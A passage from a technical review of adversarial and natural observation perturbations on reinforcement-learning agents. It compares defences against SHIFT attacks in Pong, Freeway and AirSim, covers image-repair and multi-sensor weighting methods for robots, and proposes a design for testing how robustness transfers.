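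Sun and colleagues tested five defences. SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN train the agent to withstand bounded pixel errors. DMBP and DP-DQN use diffusion models to remove the perturbation, and DP-DQN adds a policy trained to be pessimistic about the true state. The table shows average returns under SHIFT attacks at every step. AirSim is a driving simulator.

| Agent | Pong: SHIFT-O | SHIFT-I | Freeway: SHIFT-O | SHIFT-I | AirSim: SHIFT-O | SHIFT-I |
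|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no attack | 21.0 | 21.0 | 34.1 | 34.1 | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | −21.0 | 10.2 | 15.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | −21.0 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0 | −20.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

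All the defences failed almost completely in Pong. They also failed in BankHeist, where the undisturbed score was 680 and no defended agent scored above 20. Freeway is an exception to the paper's claim that SHIFT breaks every known defence. Against SHIFT-O there, SA-DQN regained 18 of the 33 points that DQN lost, so training on small pixel errors gave substantial protection against a very different observation attack. In AirSim, agents given the same kind of training did worse than DQN.

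The same defence can succeed against one observation attack and fail against another. When a PPO agent in Pong faced an ordinary pixel attack, the defence DMBP raised its score from −21 to 20.8, almost a full recovery. Under SHIFT-O, DMBP raised it from −21 to only −12.3.

Distance measures don't predict these failures well. A small object such as a ball occupies few pixels, but moving it can change which action is correct. For DP-DQN in Freeway, SHIFT-O's images had an LPIPS distance of 0.0008, less than half that of the weakest pixel attack, but reduced the return to 21.8, compared with 30.0. SHIFT-O changed fewer of the agent's actions than a one-degree rotation did (23% compared with 27%) but did more damage because it selects for harmful actions.

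These experiments include no agent trained against SHIFT, so we can't calculate the transfer or tell how much protection was achievable. Some of the loss may be unavoidable, as with the pedestrian missing from the camera image.

### Defences for several kinds of image change

Some recent defences handle more types of observation change by training on them. When Sun and colleagues retrained DMBP's diffusion model on rotated and shifted images, DMBP scored 20 in Pong under a three-degree rotation and 18.8 under a larger shift. But diffusion defences may be vulnerable to broad changes that an attacker has optimised. *TARO* (2026), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, cites evidence that low-frequency perturbations can defeat standard diffusion-based purification.

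*Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents ACO-MoE, which repairs each image before it reaches the agent, using one of several repair networks chosen for that image. In simulation, it also replaces everything except the robot and the objects it needs with a plain background. The method covers rain, snow, haze, motion blur, noise, low light and compression, and the tests switched between them every five steps on average.

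Across eight simulated tasks, the agent's mean return was 769 with clean images, 562 with damaged images and 730 with repaired images, so repair recovered 81% of the loss. Under six kinds of damage that the repair networks had not trained on, the agent with repair kept 70% to 97% of its clean return. The 70% figure is not clear evidence of transfer, because the agent kept 73% without repair under the original seven kinds of damage.

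Fang and colleagues also tested a real robot arm, whose control policy was much more sensitive to some changes than others. In tests on recorded images, rain, snow, haze, noise and compression changed the error in its predicted joint positions by at most 8%, even at full strength. Motion blur raised the error by 134% and low light by 117%. Repair increased the number of attempts the arm completed under motion blur from 3 to 35 out of 40, and in a physically darkened room with added image noise from 0 to 33 out of 40. These changes are severe, but no adversary chose them to mislead the policy.

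A robot with several sensors has another option, since the sensors can check one another. Reichlin, Pacciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Uncertainty*, train a model that predicts the next state and converts each sensor's reading into an estimate of that state. The closer an estimate is to the prediction, the more weight it gets:

$$w_i\propto\frac{1}{\|z_i-\hat z\|+\delta}$$

Here $z_i$ is the estimate from sensor $i$, $\hat z$ is the prediction and $\delta$ is a tiny constant. If one estimate is 0.1 away from the prediction and another is 1.9 away, the first gets 95% of the weight.

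The model was trained without noise and tested on seven kinds of corruption, including random noise, blocked patches and complete sensor failure. In a task where a robot arm slides an object to a target, two of its three sensors failed with a probability of 0.5 at each step. The agent scored 5.95, compared with 4.01 for the best alternative. This is good evidence that the model protects against unfamiliar observation errors, provided that a reliable sensor or prediction remains. Reichlin and colleagues leave adversarial attacks to future work. False images that follow a consistent imaginary history, like SHIFT-I's, could be harder to detect this way.

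*HOG-WAM* (2026), a robot control method, covers a narrower set of changes: mixed noise, a warm colour filter, underexposure and reduced contrast. It tests each change separately at a fixed strength, so the results don't show what happens when the changes combine or grow stronger.

### Varying the form as well as the family

Suppose a delivery robot is trained with random sensor noise. Its robustness transfer is 0.9 to a new source of random noise, 0.1 to a weak motor, and 0.1 to a constant sensor offset. The first two results alone would suggest that robustness transfers within the observation family but not beyond it. With the third, that conclusion no longer follows, because a constant sensor offset is also an observation error.

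Erdem and Üre's experiments need a control of this kind. Their observation adversary only rescales readings, so a constant offset or a frozen sensor would be a different form within the same family. For the action-trained agents, the equivalent test would replace the small push at every step with an occasional takeover of the command. The tests should also cover several strengths of each form, since Korkmaz's agents differed under weak brightness changes but not under strong ones.

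With three forms in each of the four families, testing every combination of training and test form at a single strength would take 144 comparisons. A smaller study could train one agent per family on a single form and test all four agents on all twelve forms, for 48 comparisons. Training and testing an agent on each of the other eight forms would then show whether a low score reflects poor transfer or a disturbance that no available training method can handle.
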